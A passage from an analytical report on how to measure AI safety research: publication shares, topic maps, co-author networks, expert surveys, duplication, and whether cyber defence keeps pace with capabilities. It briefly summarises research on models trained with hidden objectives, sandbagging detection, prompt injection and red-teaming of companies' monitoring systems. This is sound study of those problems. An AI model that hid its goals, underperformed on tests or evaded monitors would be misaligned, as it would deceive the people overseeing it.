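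The samples are small, with only about six OpenAI posts a year. If three of six posts concerned safety, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from 12% to 88%. Fitting a curve across several years narrows this interval, but Finke acknowledged that the companies' 90% intervals overlapped or nearly did.

Readers of Finke's article on a discussion forum raised more serious problems. Finke had not searched the separate website where Anthropic posts much of its safety research, so the fall at Anthropic may be partly or wholly an artefact. Finke acknowledged the omission and planned a new version. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share for reasons unrelated to its language models. One reader also argued that no one can answer the question from public data, because companies publish little of the research that makes frontier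 models more capable. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months, but the reader replied that they rarely do.

The other two counts are only a partial check. In ETO's update, safety accounts for 7 to 9% of the AI articles from Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Meta, above the American average of 4.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten companies with the most safety articles, although the tenth had only 76. At the conferences, 74 safety papers have at least one author from OpenAI and 51 have at least one from Anthropic. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 but its staff led only 42, so a company's apparent contribution also depends on how one credits joint work.

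### From papers to effort

A share of papers equals a share of effort only if safety research and other research yield papers at the same rate. Let e be the share of research effort that goes to safety, and suppose that a month of safety research yields k times as many counted papers as a month of other research. The safety share of papers is then

ke / (ke + 1 − e).

If safety research produces as many papers per unit of effort as other AI research, a paper share of 8.3% means that 8.3% of effort goes to safety. If it produces three times as many, safety's share of effort is 2.9%. If it produces half as many, the share is 15%.

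At the leading companies, k (the publication rate for safety research divided by the rate for other research) is probably well above 1. Suppose a company publishes half of its safety research and 5% of its other research, so that k is 10. If half of its publications were about safety, only 9% of its research effort would be going to safety. If it then published only 2% of its other research, safety's share of its publications would rise from 50% to 71% with no change in how it divided its effort. OpenAI's rising share could reflect more safety research, more secrecy about capabilities, or both, and titles are not enough to tell which.

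It isn't clear whether k is above or below 1 for the field as a whole. Companies withhold capability research, which raises k. But the conference count leaves out a great deal of safety research in blog posts, reports and workshop papers, which lowers k. ETO's *Documentation* also warns that military and commercial researchers may never write up their work, and ETO can't estimate how much is missing.

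Secrecy cannot plausibly explain the rise at the conferences, though. For the 999 safety papers of 2026 to be only 1.5% of the total, as in 2023, the conferences would have had to accept about 65,000 papers instead of 12,000, and companies aren't holding back 53,000 papers. The research they do hold back may matter out of proportion to its quantity, since it concerns the most capable models and uses far more computing power than a typical university project.

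Classifier error could also explain the rise. In 2019, the language model marked nine of 2,701 papers as safety research, so it wrongly marked at most 0.33% of papers that year. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 safety papers in 2026 would be mistakes. The error rate may have grown, however, because far more papers now study language models, and researchers may describe ordinary reliability work as safety because the topic has become popular. The classifier reads only titles and abstracts, so it could mistake such work for safety research.

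Paper counts also give every paper the same weight. In ETO's older release, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16, which suggests that safety research is not unusually weak. But citations are unevenly distributed. In the newer release, 14% of American safety articles are among the most cited tenth of their year, and they receive 68% of all citations to American safety articles. Citations measure attention rather than usefulness, and a method that a company adopts without publicity may receive very few.

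### AI-assisted papers and the arXiv cap

AI tools are changing how many papers researchers can produce with a given amount of effort. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a temporary limit for every submitter from 1 October while arXiv worked out new practices. Authors may now submit up to two papers a month and have up to three under consideration at once (Gault, 2026). Moderators had seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more researchers splitting one study into several articles. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

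This surge barely affects ETO's published figures, which end in 2024, but it probably affects the conference numbers. Peer review removes many weak papers, but conferences that accept a fairly steady fraction of submissions will accept more papers when they receive more. Part of the growth from 370 safety papers in 2024 to 999 in 2026 may therefore reflect faster writing and coding rather than more people working on safety.

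AI tools are less likely to inflate the safety share than the number of safety papers, because they speed up other research too. The share would be inflated only if the tools helped more with safety papers than with other papers. This may be true for some safety work, since a researcher can automate much of a red-teaming study on a public model, whereas a new training method may need expensive experiments. None of the three counts measures whether AI tools help more with safety papers.

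Changes in arXiv's rules will also complicate future counts. Gault noted that in late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. ETO's definition includes reviews and analytical commentary, so its count could fall even if researchers did as much work as before. Finke suggested weighting papers by their number of authors. Counting each author once a year would do more to limit the effect of AI-assisted writing, since a researcher who used AI to write six papers instead of two would still count as one person.

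## Topic maps, co-author networks and expert surveys: gaps and silos

Publishing more safety papers helps little if most of them address the same few questions. Three studies have mapped researchers' topics and co-authors, and several groups have listed questions they think deserve more work. Comparing the maps with the lists suggests some likely gaps and silos. None of the studies measured duplication, which requires different methods.

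### What three companies published from 2022 to 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wrote *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. They collected 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated between January 2022 and July 2024, on building AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. A paper qualified if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They put each paper into the best-fitting of 11 categories. Because companies do not publish everything, the researchers also considered whether work in each category would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful.

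| Category | Papers | Incentives for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help with rules that require explanations |
| Robustness | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses such as surgery |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly expect them |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Could make agents less valuable |
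| Honesty | 3 | Fewer false answers, though some methods are still very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely to improve current products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Could alarm the public and invite regulation |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Nobody knows which company to blame for a failure |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Likely to grow |

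The largest category, with nearly two-fifths of the papers, includes training on human ratings, so safety research in this area also improves the product. Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of the interpretability papers, which may be due more to its history than to commercial incentives.

The counts are probably too low in some categories. Companies have good reason to keep robustness research secret, since a published defence helps attackers plan around it. The search also missed relevant work such as DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, because its title contained none of the search terms. The count of zero for multi-agent safety therefore doesn't mean that the companies did no work on it.

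Delaney and colleagues thought some overlap was worthwhile. They thought governments and philanthropists should fund safety evaluations even if companies already run many, because a company may design tests that its own models can easily pass.

### How the three predictions turned out

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly unless someone outside the companies supported them. That prediction now looks wrong for model organisms, partly right for multi-agent safety and mostly right for safety by design.

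Companies have studied model organisms, which are models deliberately given flaws, despite the argument that they would neglect this research. The argument was that it brings a company little praise and makes it easier to sue, since it would have known about the danger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. The same year, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad answers. In Britain, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

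The conference count found only five papers on model organisms in eight years, but the low number mostly reflects how the papers were counted. Companies often publish such work on their own websites, and a classifier that assigns each paper one label may put it under deception.

Companies are publishing more on multi-agent safety, but much of it is conceptual. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes ways to govern markets of interacting agents. At the conferences, multi-agent safety accounts for only 2% of safety papers. Delaney and colleagues had noticed that companies have one incentive to work on it, because they need the agents they sell to work well together. That incentive has probably become stronger as agents have spread.

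Safety by design means replacing current methods with fundamentally safer ones, for example by proving mathematically that a system's risk stays below some limit. Organisations outside the AI companies have taken up this work. Delaney and colleagues noted that a British government agency had put £59 million into one such programme, and in 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue another. Company research under this name tends to be more modest. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues, several of them at Google, built a protective layer around an ordinary model to limit what an agent can do when it encounters hidden instructions.

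The mistake about model organisms probably arose because Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and founders out of their analysis. They did so because the effect of those values on research was unclear, but all three companies began partly as attempts to reduce the risks of AI. Commercial incentives seem to be a poor guide to research that a few motivated employees can do with the models they already have, though they may be more useful for predicting research that would require a company to build a different product.

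The forecast for control of untrusted models has been accurate so far. The companies had published nothing on it by mid-2024, but by July 2026 AISI had a team that attacked the monitoring systems used inside frontier AI companies to find weaknesses.

### Research on systems already in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined the risks of AI products after release, which Delaney's group had excluded. It compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025.

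They dealt with joint papers by fractional counting. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, then OpenAI gets half a paper and half the citations. This reduces the universities' safety and reliability papers from 795 to 438 and the companies' from 383 to 255. These are 12% of the universities' 3,578 papers on generative AI and 17% of the companies' 1,527. (One of the study's tables gives smaller totals that leave out the safety papers. Dividing by those would produce 14% and 20%.)

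Company research concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them, mostly before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with the high-risk areas that Strauss and colleagues searched for, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
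| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Universities published about six papers on medicine or misinformation for every one from a company. For generative AI as a whole, the ratio was a little over two to one. Companies nearly matched universities only on accuracy, which includes made-up answers and coding errors. Customers notice these errors quickly, so this fits the argument that companies study the failures that cost them money. None of the papers on behaviour examined addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

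The figures are rough because they come from keyword searches. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search would miss many papers on diagnosis. The finance search was too broad, since it counted any paper containing the word "financial". Only 18% of those papers were about safety, which leaves about eight safety papers on finance in five years. That looks like little research given a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which experts judged information, finance and national security to be the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks.

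Citation counts in the study are even less reliable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. But the data left out the citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training with human feedback, about 13,000 in all. Including them would have raised OpenAI's recorded total for all its papers, 17,709, by almost three-quarters.

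The shortage of company papers may reflect a silo more than a gap in knowledge. Companies record how people use their models and where the models fail, and Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise models in response. But companies seldom publish what they learn, partly because evidence of harm could be used against them in court. Outside researchers have to rely on news reports and a few collections of leaked or donated conversations. Strauss and colleagues proposed tiered access, in which approved academics would see limited samples of usage records, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would need some legal protection in return. More funding for university research on deployed systems would achieve less without such access.

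### How separate are AI safety and AI ethics?

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Many see safety researchers' interest in future catastrophes as a distraction, while some safety researchers find demands for justice too vague to build into software. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the two groups work together.

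Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected those with keywords associated with safety or ethics, then had a language model remove papers about other subjects. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both. They then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with just one paper. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two authors who were both in safety or both in ethics.

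Homophily is the tendency to associate with similar people. A homophily figure such as 83% means little without a baseline. If 90% of authors were in safety and everyone chose partners at random, 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of links would still join authors on the same side. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against randomly shuffled labels but did not report the homophily this produced, though it can be worked out from their other figures. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. So for every 100 links between the two sides, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Safety authors therefore have 55% of all link ends, and random pairing would put 0.55² + 0.45² = 51% of links on the same side. The observed 83% is about two-thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation.

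Comparing the real network with one whose labels are shuffled probably exaggerates the social divide. An author's label depends on the keywords in all of their papers, including the joint paper that created the link. If two people write one paper together and one each alone, the joint paper supplies about half the evidence for both labels, so the labels will often match even if neither person cares which side a co-author comes from. Shuffling the labels removes this connection, which makes the real network look more unusual than it is. A fairer test would label each pair using only the papers they did not write together.

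The labels also don't show that about 51% of authors in the network had keywords from both lists. The three percentages are consistent only if the calculation dropped these authors or assigned each of them to a side. Some may count as mixed only because a safety paper mentioned transparency. Still, the field is not deeply divided if half of its regular authors touch on both subjects.

The silos look less severe when measured by network distance. The table shows the share of author pairs connected by a chain of co-authors up to a given length.

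| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If authors were labelled at random, 21.5% of mixed pairs would be within five steps of each other, so the two groups are further apart than they would be by chance. But an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author. Much of the apparent separation arises because safety researchers are so closely connected to each other.

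Roytburg and Miller also described the connections between safety and ethics as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people would appear between almost any two groups in the network.

Co-authorship is an incomplete test for silos. People can read and use each other's work without writing together, and Roytburg and Miller did not study citations. It also misses job changes. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by companies and universities, but pointed out that researchers constantly move between the two.

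If the divide between ethics and safety researchers causes duplication, it is most likely where the two groups study similar problems under different names. Ethics researchers work on transparency and safety researchers on interpretability, and both want to know why a model produced a given answer. A team searching the literature for one term could easily miss results published under the other.

### Stated priorities and published papers

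Maps of existing papers do not show which missing topics matter. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, also led from IAPS, asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. Respondents chose the fields they knew and scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- Importance: solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
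- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average scores to rank the areas. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first. Tests of whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came next, followed by tests for deception, monitoring of AI agents, and tests of hacking ability. Mathematical theory about how models learn ranked near the bottom.

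The exact order means little, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part and only three of them rated the importance of the top area. If one of those three had given it 4 instead of 5, its score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.8 and it would have dropped to third place. The scores for monitoring agents, with nine ratings, and detecting hidden abilities, with 16, are more reliable.

A deeper problem with using the survey to find gaps is that O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written well-known papers on the listed areas to rate their own fields. An area without researchers would therefore have no one to rate it. They dropped 29 of the 105 areas for lack of responses, and the most neglected topics may be among them. The ranking also doesn't directly account for how many people already work on an area, so a crowded topic can score highly.

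Other lists help to check the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a 2025 conference of scientists from several parts of the world. It covers building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. That includes most of the field, so the list is more useful as evidence that researchers from rival countries can agree than as a guide to what a funder should choose. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is more specific. In it, the institute warned in October 2026 that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier models, and that risks now emerge while a model is still in development. In December, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) added that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

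The next table compares these priorities with the conference papers since 2019 and the company papers that Delaney's group counted.

| Topic | Rank in the 2025 survey | Also stressed by | Conference papers (of 2,328) | Company papers (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2nd, 5th | *Singapore Consensus*, AISI | 55 | 9 |
| Deception and scheming | 3rd | AISI | 34 | 3 |
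| Monitoring | 4th | *Singapore Consensus*, AISI | 53 | No category |
| Multi-agent safety | 7th, 8th, 11th | Cooperative AI Foundation | 45 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 12th, 13th | Anthropic | 657 | 19 |
| Control | 15th | AISI | 9 | 0 |

Experts ranked monitoring well above interpretability, but the conferences accepted twelve times as many papers on interpretability. A university team can study the inside of a small open model cheaply, while monitoring research is much easier for a company with thousands of agents to watch. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that interpretability gets too much attention, but it does suggest that university funders should consider access to such agents as well as money.

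Low counts mean different things for different topics. Dangerous-capability tests are probably not a gap, because companies and government institutes run many of them and publish the results as reports, if at all. AISI published two studies of biological AI tools in October 2026 alone, whereas three conference papers on biological risks appeared in eight years. Multi-agent safety is more likely to be a gap. It scores high in the survey but low in every count, and secrecy is a less obvious explanation because much of the work needs no dangerous information.

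The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because overlapping groups of people drew them up and can all miss the same thing. The Singapore document builds on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Bengio, and AISI coordinated that review's early editions. The maps also overlap, since Strauss and colleagues reused some of the data Delaney's group collected.

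Experts consider some security problems vital but too big for a small grant. In the 2025 survey, controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and protecting the supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the security company Irregular, similarly describes many of the most important tasks as among the hardest, requiring partnerships between AI companies, security organisations and governments. It ranks shared resources, assessment methods and incident response procedures as the most cost-effective, and the field mostly lacks these. Irregular sells AI security services, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the two rankings together make a good case for joint funding in security, where separate small projects may achieve little.

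Only one respondent to the IAPS survey worked mainly in government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security* surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and specialists in 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a central finding was that the US government cannot verify frontier AI companies' claims. Respondents also worried that officials' dependence on industry expertise could let the industry shape its own regulation. Technical researchers mostly wanted better tests, while these officials wanted someone other than the companies to be able to run them. A company evaluation that repeats a government one could look like duplication on a topic map, but it would address this concern.

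### How to measure duplication

None of these studies shows how much work is duplicated. A topic map puts two papers on interpretability in the same category even if they have nothing else in common. A co-author network shows who has published together, but researchers who haven't may be working on different problems. Experts can say that a topic is crowded without knowing whether its researchers repeat each other's work.

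A direct measurement would require finding pairs of projects that did nearly the same work, then establishing what each team knew and what the second result added. This could be done in four steps.

1. Compare texts. Software can turn each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar abstracts get similar numbers. Roytburg and Miller drew a map of their papers this way, though they did not use it to look for duplicates. The 2,328 conference safety papers form about 2.7 million pairs. If the software wrongly flagged one pair in 10,000, people would have about 270 false alarms to read through, which is manageable.

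2. Compare dates. If a project takes six months and two teams publish within three weeks of each other, the second team cannot have started after reading the first team's paper. It may still have heard about the work privately, so researchers would need to check drafts, code histories and acknowledgments, or ask the teams.

3. Judge what the second result added. Experts could read the first paper, state how confident they are in its main claim, then read the second and answer again. A large change would mean that the second team had supplied useful evidence. The experts should also look for new methods or data, since a second paper can be valuable without changing anyone's confidence.

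4. Look for unpublished work. Text comparison misses teams that gave up when someone else published first, and companies that never publish. An anonymous survey could ask researchers how often they had abandoned a project for this reason.

Researchers can identify duplicated work in structural biology because biologists deposit protein structures in a shared database, usually before they publish. *Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the deposit dates to identify teams that had worked on the same structure without each other's results. The teams that came second received about 20% fewer citations, so other scientists did not treat the second result as worthless. AI safety has no such database. A confidential register of new projects could help identify duplicated work, and might also prevent some of it if the people running the register told teams about close matches. Companies would probably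 be reluctant to list their most valuable work.

### Sparse autoencoders: waste or confirmation?

A well-known coincidence from 2023 shows how these steps would work. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as academic citations and Korean text, which makes it difficult to tell what the model is doing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these meanings. It takes the activity x of a group of neurons and describes it using a much larger set of features f, of which only a few are active at once. It then tries to reconstruct the original activity from those features. If x̂ is the reconstruction, training minimises

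|x − x̂|² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. If the method works, each feature stands for something a person can recognise.

In December 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published an interim report, *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, that tested the method mainly on artificial data. Two teams then applied it to language models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October, 19 days later. Both teams reported that the features they found were easier to understand than individual neurons. Software that compared texts and dates would almost certainly flag the two papers.

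The second paper still helped confirm the first. Cunningham's team used small public models with several layers. Anthropic's team built a single-layer model, where it could trace the effects of features in more detail, and split 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Both people and software judged whether the features made sense. Because the method worked in different models, with different code and different judges, readers had better reason to believe that the first success was not a fluke. The second paper was not a strict replication, because Anthropic had not set out to check the other team's result.

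The agreement also had limits. Both teams mainly asked whether the features were understandable, and neither showed that they were the best tool for a practical safety task. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, that a much simpler method detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), repeated the training with different random starting points. In one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features matched. A third team that ran the 2023 experiments on another small model would probably have discovered neither problem.

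In May 2024 Anthropic published a much larger study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and 16 days later OpenAI published one on GPT-4. Each company could study only its own model, so neither could have used the other's features. But both had to work out how to train very large autoencoders, including how to stop many features from staying permanently inactive. If they solved these engineering problems separately, some of that work may have been wasted, and exchanging methods earlier could have saved money without losing the benefit of two results. Later that year Google DeepMind reduced such costs for other researchers by releasing Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 trained autoencoders for its open models. Researchers who use Gemma Scope don't have to train their own autoencoders, but any faults in it will affect all of their work.

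## Technical measurements: whether defence keeps pace with capability

Whether research protects anyone depends on what current models can do and on how quickly defenders find weaknesses, repair them and get the repairs installed. Paper counts and topic maps cannot measure either of these.

### Three meanings of keeping pace

When people argue about whether defence is keeping pace, they may be comparing different things.

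- Growth rates. Defence keeps pace if it improves as fast, in percentage terms, as the capabilities it has to withstand.
- Time lag. Defence keeps pace if only a short time passes between the first sign of a new danger and a defence that works against it. For some dangers the clock is still running. The programmer Simon Willison gave the name "prompt injection" to hidden instructions that hijack an AI system in September 2022, and in December 2025 OpenAI still thought the problem unlikely ever to be fully solved.
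- Unprotected systems. Defence keeps pace if the number of exposed systems is stable or falling. A software repair, or patch, protects nobody who hasn't installed it.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose AI tools find 100 flaws in the first month and developers repair 20. After that, discoveries grow by 10% a month and repairs by 20%. Growth rates favour defence from the start, but monthly repairs don't overtake monthly discoveries until the 20th month. By then, about 2,000 known flaws remain unrepaired. The average repair time may look good throughout because it usually includes only repaired flaws.

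Growth rates are also the hardest of the three to apply, because capability and defence have no common unit. Nobody knows how many secure software libraries would offset a ten-point rise on a capability test.

### How fast capabilities are rising

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

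L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L is better. If the logarithms are natural, e^L is the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published this figure for the company's models and proposed it as a measure that developers could share. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity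 fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

The cause of the acceleration matters for defenders. If AI systems are speeding up the research that improves them, the faster pace may last or increase. gw (2026) suggests instead, in a pseudonymous forum post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the pace could slow again once OpenAI has caught up. OpenAI's data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic's data could help, and Kaplan (2026) has now published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

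Loss also does not capture much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that the loss of OpenAI's models had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training. He also warned that the test set was small and that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens might distort the older figures.

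In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four other measures of capability and found strong evidence that three had accelerated, driven by models trained to reason before answering. So capabilities were already rising faster during some of the years when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The new fall in loss seems to be a second source of progress, and the two together are worse for defenders than either alone.

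A different kind of measure is how much research AI agents can do themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished delegated research tasks without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

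The researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks involving complex code that runs finished models. If a team delegated equal numbers of the two kinds of task, its average success rate would be 52%. If it then delegated four checks for every coding task, the average would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledged that its mix of tasks had changed, so the doubling is an uncertain measure of how much the agents improved.

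METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids part of this problem by measuring results. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But the assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. At a parliamentary hearing in November, the British MP Liam Byrne cited those redactions as a reason to doubt that companies would accept independent checks.

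### Four to seven months for defenders

The AI Security Institute (AISI) directly tests the ability to attack computers, which none of these figures measures. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In April 2026, it found that Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks.

AISI also estimates that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, now take four to seven months to match the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten. This lag matters because a company can monitor how customers use a closed model, suspend their accounts or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can do none of these things, and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore have roughly four to seven months from when a closed model first has a given ability until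 any attacker can get that ability in a model that no company monitors.

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that flaws in devices that connect company networks to the internet took a median of 32 days to repair.

| Step | Days | Basis |
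|---|---|---|
| A defender finds the flaw with a new closed model | 30 | Assumption |
| The developer writes and publishes a patch | 90 | Project Zero's usual deadline |
| The owner of an affected system installs it | 32 | Verizon's median |
| Total | 152 | |

A typical repair would be in place before the open model arrived if the lag were six to ten months (about 180 to 300 days), but it might not be if the lag were four to seven months (about 120 to 210 days). Many developers take less than 90 days, which makes a timely repair more likely. But Verizon found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws within the year, so a large minority of systems would miss any of these deadlines.

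The window is also shorter for criminals who get around a closed model's safeguards and for governments that steal its weights, because neither has to wait for an open model. It may be longer for attackers who lack the skill or computing power to run a large open model. The two ranges are inexact and overlap at six to seven months, so the lag may have shrunk by less than the 2.5 months between their midpoints (8 and 5.5 months).

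### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best controlled test of automated defence is probably the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency DARPA ran with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built systems that had to find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025.

The organisers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs written in C or Java, about 54 million lines of code in total. The scoring favoured repair over discovery, with up to six points for repairing a flaw without breaking the program and up to two for demonstrating it. Points fell over time to half their value by the deadline. A system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score, which discouraged guessing.

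DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the finalists' combined results, and the agency had published similar figures for the semifinal.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) |
| Repairs as a share of flaws found | 68% | 80% |
| Real flaws found by accident | 1 | 18 |

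Discovery and repair both improved a lot in a year, and repair improved slightly faster. The final's tasks differed from the semifinal's, so the comparison isn't exact. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and the average task cost about $152.

The real flaws are a better guide to ordinary software, because nobody designed them for a contest. The systems produced patches for 11 of the 18 real flaws, or 61%, compared with 80% of the planted flaws they had found. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. Real flaws may well be harder to repair, too, since the organisers had to know that each planted flaw had a solution.

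Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits for their models, along with technical help. The teams combined commercial models with older software-testing methods and agreed to release their systems as open source. The winner, Team Atlanta, included people from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, and received $4 million. The division of work was unusually clear, with the government setting the problem and paying for success, companies supplying models they already had, and mostly academic teams building the tools.

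The contest also produced rare evidence about the value of having several teams work on the same problem. Team Atlanta's system found 43 of the planted flaws and repaired 31. The seven teams' systems together found 54 and repaired 43, so the other six teams added 11 discoveries and 12 repairs. Many of their other results must have repeated Team Atlanta's. But a funder who had backed only Team Atlanta would have missed more than a quarter of the repairs, and could not have known in advance that it was the best team.

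The results are more than a year old, and today's models would almost certainly do better. A larger limitation is that the contest ended when a system submitted its patch. Outside the contest, the program's maintainers must then check the patch, publish it and persuade users to install it.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

When defenders find and patch flaws one at a time, the next model may find flaws they missed. Formal verification can rule out some kinds of flaw entirely. A programmer states a property precisely, for example that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, and then proves mathematically that the code always has that property. A computer checks the proof. If the proof is correct, there is no violation for even a far stronger model to find.
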